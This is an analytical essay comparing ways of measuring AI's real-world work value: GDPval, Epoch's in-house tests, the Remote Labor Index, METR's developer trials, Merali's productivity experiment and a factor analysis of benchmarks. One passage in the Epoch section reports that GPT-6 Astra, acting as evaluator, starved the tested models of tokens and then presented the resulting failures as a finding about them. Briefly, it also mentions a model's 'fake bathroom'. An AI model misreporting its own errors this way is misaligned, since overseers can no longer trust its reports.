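AI scores much higher on OpenAI's GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. There are more than 1,000 tasks, and a typical one might be to make a slide deck on the risks in three financial reports, according to Towards AI's newsletter *TAI #183*. An expert compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

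When the test launched in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, compared with 12.4% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

OpenAI has since developed GDPval v2, which uses longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI gained some credibility by publishing a first round that a competitor won, but outsiders cannot check the new results because GDPval v2 is internal.

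Towards AI also reports that GPT-5.2 did the tasks about 11 times as fast as people and for less than 1% of the cost. Those figures cover running the model but not the time an employee needs to check the slides before a client sees them.

### Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work.

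The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

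Epoch published another round of trials on 17 November, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

Epoch's method makes such a result more likely. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a task that asked for a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch had partly automated that step. Removing easy tasks helps the test keep showing what models can't do. But if Epoch keeps removing them, models could take over more and more of its work while still failing the test. To follow automation at Epoch, a reader would need to know how many tasks it has removed as well as the scores.

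### Why the results differ so much

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | Epoch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 complete freelance projects | Over 1,000 single tasks | 11 tasks in October 2026 |
| Standard | At least as good as the freelancer's work | At least as good as a professional's, in a blind comparison | Every requirement for an employee's work |
| Context | The client's brief and files | Instructions and files for the task | About what a new employee gets |
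| Best early result | 2.5% | 47.6% | 65% of requirements |
| Later result | 15.8% | 83.0% on the original version | None of six models met the standard in November |

A complete project often has several parts, and the client needs all of them. Suppose a project has four parts and an agent does each one acceptably 47.6% of the time, the best rate on GDPval at launch. If the parts succeed or fail independently, the agent completes about 5% of projects (0.476⁴), not far from the Remote Labor Index's 2.5%. The types of work also differ. Freelance projects in 3D design and animation require software that agents handle badly, while many office tasks need only a document or spreadsheet.

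The same arithmetic applies to Epoch's rubric, so a model can improve a lot on individual requirements before it completes many tasks. Hong and colleagues think this could help explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its test scores, and they expect firms to give models more tasks as they reach 100%.

GDPval's grading is more lenient in one respect, because the expert only has to prefer the AI's work or find it equally good, even if an employer couldn't use it. If both reports contain a serious mistake, the AI's report can still win. Preferences also don't measure how bad the losing reports are, which matters a lot if one contains an invented legal citation.

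Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more background information about the task. In many jobs, workers have to find that information first, perhaps by asking a colleague which of two spreadsheets is current. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* argues that self-contained projects leave out what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building a client's trust. OpenAI itself accepts that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that someone can write down.

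The tests also differ from ordinary use in that nobody repairs the AI's mistakes. Let H be the time a professional needs to do a job alone and R the time needed to instruct the AI and check its work. If w is the share of jobs the AI does acceptably and f is the share of H needed to repair a failed job, the average time with AI is

T = R + (1 − w) × f × H

For a 10-hour project and Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, AI saves time only if instructions and checking take less than about 1.6 hours, assuming the professional has to start again after every failure (f = 1). If a failed attempt still saves half the work (f = 0.5), the limit rises to 5.8 hours. AI can therefore save a lot of time even when its automation rate is low, or little time when the rate is high but the work takes long to check. Researchers have to watch people use AI to find out how much time it saves.

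### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

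Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, but afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The main strength of this design is the random choice, which meant METR's developers couldn't save AI for the easier tasks. The study of one software company by He and colleagues had to allow for developers choosing when to use AI. But METR's sample of 16 people is small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The trial is good evidence against a large speed-up for these developers with these tools, but weaker evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code.

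The formula helps explain the slowdown. The developers knew their code so well that H was already low, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent time writing instructions, waiting, and checking answers they then rejected.

A later METR test looked at the repairs more directly by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial and letting it work alone. Its solutions passed the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks, but none was good enough to merge without changes. Those that passed still needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes of work, often on documentation, test coverage or code quality. The automated tests missed these problems even though they weren't faulty, unlike the tests for many items in SWE-bench Verified.

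METR began a larger developer trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result was statistically significant.

These estimates are probably too low. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and this recruitment problem grows as AI gets better. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason, presumably those where they expected AI to help most. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data only weak evidence of how much.

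### Consultants, analysts and managers

A much larger trial, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), found big gains. Merali randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 language models. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable task, and another $15 if experienced professionals rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

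AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. Workers with AI earned $1.79 a minute, including bonuses, about 146% more than the $0.73 earned by those without it. Roughly half of the gain came from speed and half from quality.

The gains came mostly from analysis and writing, where AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute. In tasks that required several steps with other tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 a minute and could have been due to chance. Participants could use only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so the trial provides little evidence about agents that can operate the spreadsheet themselves.

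Merali also estimates that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a 6.3% reduction in that time. He attributes 56% of the yearly gain to more computing and 44% to better methods.

The 8% figure is less certain than these numbers suggest. Its p-value was about 0.04, which implies a 95% interval from almost nothing to about 15% a year. The calculation also treats workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Unless it separately accounts for the effect of having any AI at all, it can show progress where there was none. Suppose models released one, two and three years after that date all cut working time by 20%. A straight line fitted to those three groups and the group without AI, all of equal size, would show an improvement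 of 6 percentage points a year, even though the models were equally good.

Merali puts his estimates into the framework Acemoglu used and calculates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that models will keep improving at the same pace. His own results give some reason to doubt the 20% figure, because the quality of the work people did with models stayed the same from one generation to the next, even though models trained with more computing power did better work on their own. Merali thinks people stop once the work is good enough. If so, better models may save time without improving the result, at least while a person decides when the work is finished.

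The METR and Merali results are compatible because the trials tested different kinds of work. METR's developers knew their projects thoroughly and had to meet the standards of people who would maintain the code for years. Merali's workers did short, unfamiliar tasks with the information supplied, so AI could contribute more and its output needed less checking. Neither trial gives a speed-up that would apply to office work in general.

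### Do economic benchmarks measure anything of their own?

Tests of real work are expensive, which raises the question of whether they measure anything that ordinary benchmarks don't. Zhu (2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using scores that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations of AI models, where a configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or work with tools. These include GDPval and a test in which agents handle banking requests. The main analysis uses the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

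Zhu used factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study intelligence tests. It assumes that hidden quantities, called factors, make scores on different tests rise and fall together. With one factor, model i's score on benchmark j is

score = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the model's general capability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is everything specific to that benchmark. If two standardised benchmarks each have a λ of 0.9, their scores have a correlation of 0.81. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

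This agreement arises partly because newer models score higher on everything. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Zhu therefore subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. In a version with three factors, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%, but it still dominated. The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own, so by this test they measure much the same thing as the other benchmarks.

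Zhu's predictive test hides one economic benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other 11. Adding two more factors to a single general factor improved the predictions slightly, which suggests that the general factor doesn't contain all the useful information. The extra factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. This held for the linear methods, which predicted best, but the extra factors increased the error with methods based on decision trees.

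Zhu concludes that the two tests give opposite answers and that researchers should use both, but the tests disagree less than this suggests. The extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so a single score misses something, though nothing in the results suggests that what it misses is specific to paid work. When hiding each economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three as predictors. Hiding all four together would have better tested whether academic benchmarks can predict economic ones.

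This weakens the claim that ordinary benchmarks don't track useful work, but only for the ranking of models. Factor analysis standardises the scores, which removes information about how high they are. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on an academic test and complete 2%, 8% and 16% of paid projects. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.96, yet the best model fails 84% of the projects. An employer could use the academic test to choose the best of the three models, but not to estimate how much of the work it would complete.

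Epoch's November result fits this pattern, since the two models that led the ECI still failed Epoch's work test. The ranking isn't always reliable either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did well with Andon Labs' simulated vending machine, but completed only three projects (1.25%) in the Remote Labor Index, fewer than some older systems. With so few completed, chance or weak supporting software could explain the low score.

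Zhu's study shows how economic benchmarks relate to other benchmarks, but not whether any of them predicts what customers will pay for or how much time a firm will save.

### Known tasks, but no sale

It is much easier to tell what has improved in these trials than in revenue or mileage figures. When the Remote Labor Index rises, agents have completed more of the same 240 projects, whereas revenue and mileage can grow just because a company adds customers or cars. Researchers can also inspect the failures, which is how they found GPT-5.5's fake bathroom. METR's and Merali's trials add a comparison group, so researchers can estimate what would have happened without AI.

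The trials can also give results early. Epoch tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the day of its public launch. But trials with people take months, and models change faster than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already old when many readers first heard about METR's 19% slowdown, and few developers still use the tools METR tested. To keep such a measure current, researchers have to recruit new workers and pay for human grading each time they repeat a trial.

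The small samples limit what anyone can infer about the wider economy. Eleven tasks at a research institute can't represent office work, and even 240 freelance projects leave out jobs that depend on long relationships or physical presence. Revenue, by contrast, covers every paying customer, including those whose work researchers haven't thought to test.

None of the trials includes a sale of the AI's work, either. The prices in the Remote Labor Index are what clients paid freelancers, and Merali chose the pay in his experiment. If agents could reliably design rings for $50, the price of ring design would probably fall well below what the freelancer received, so adding up the old prices of automated projects would overstate what the agents could earn. A real client might also accept a slightly worse ring design that arrives the same afternoon, or refuse a better one because there would be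 no one to call if the stone didn't fit.
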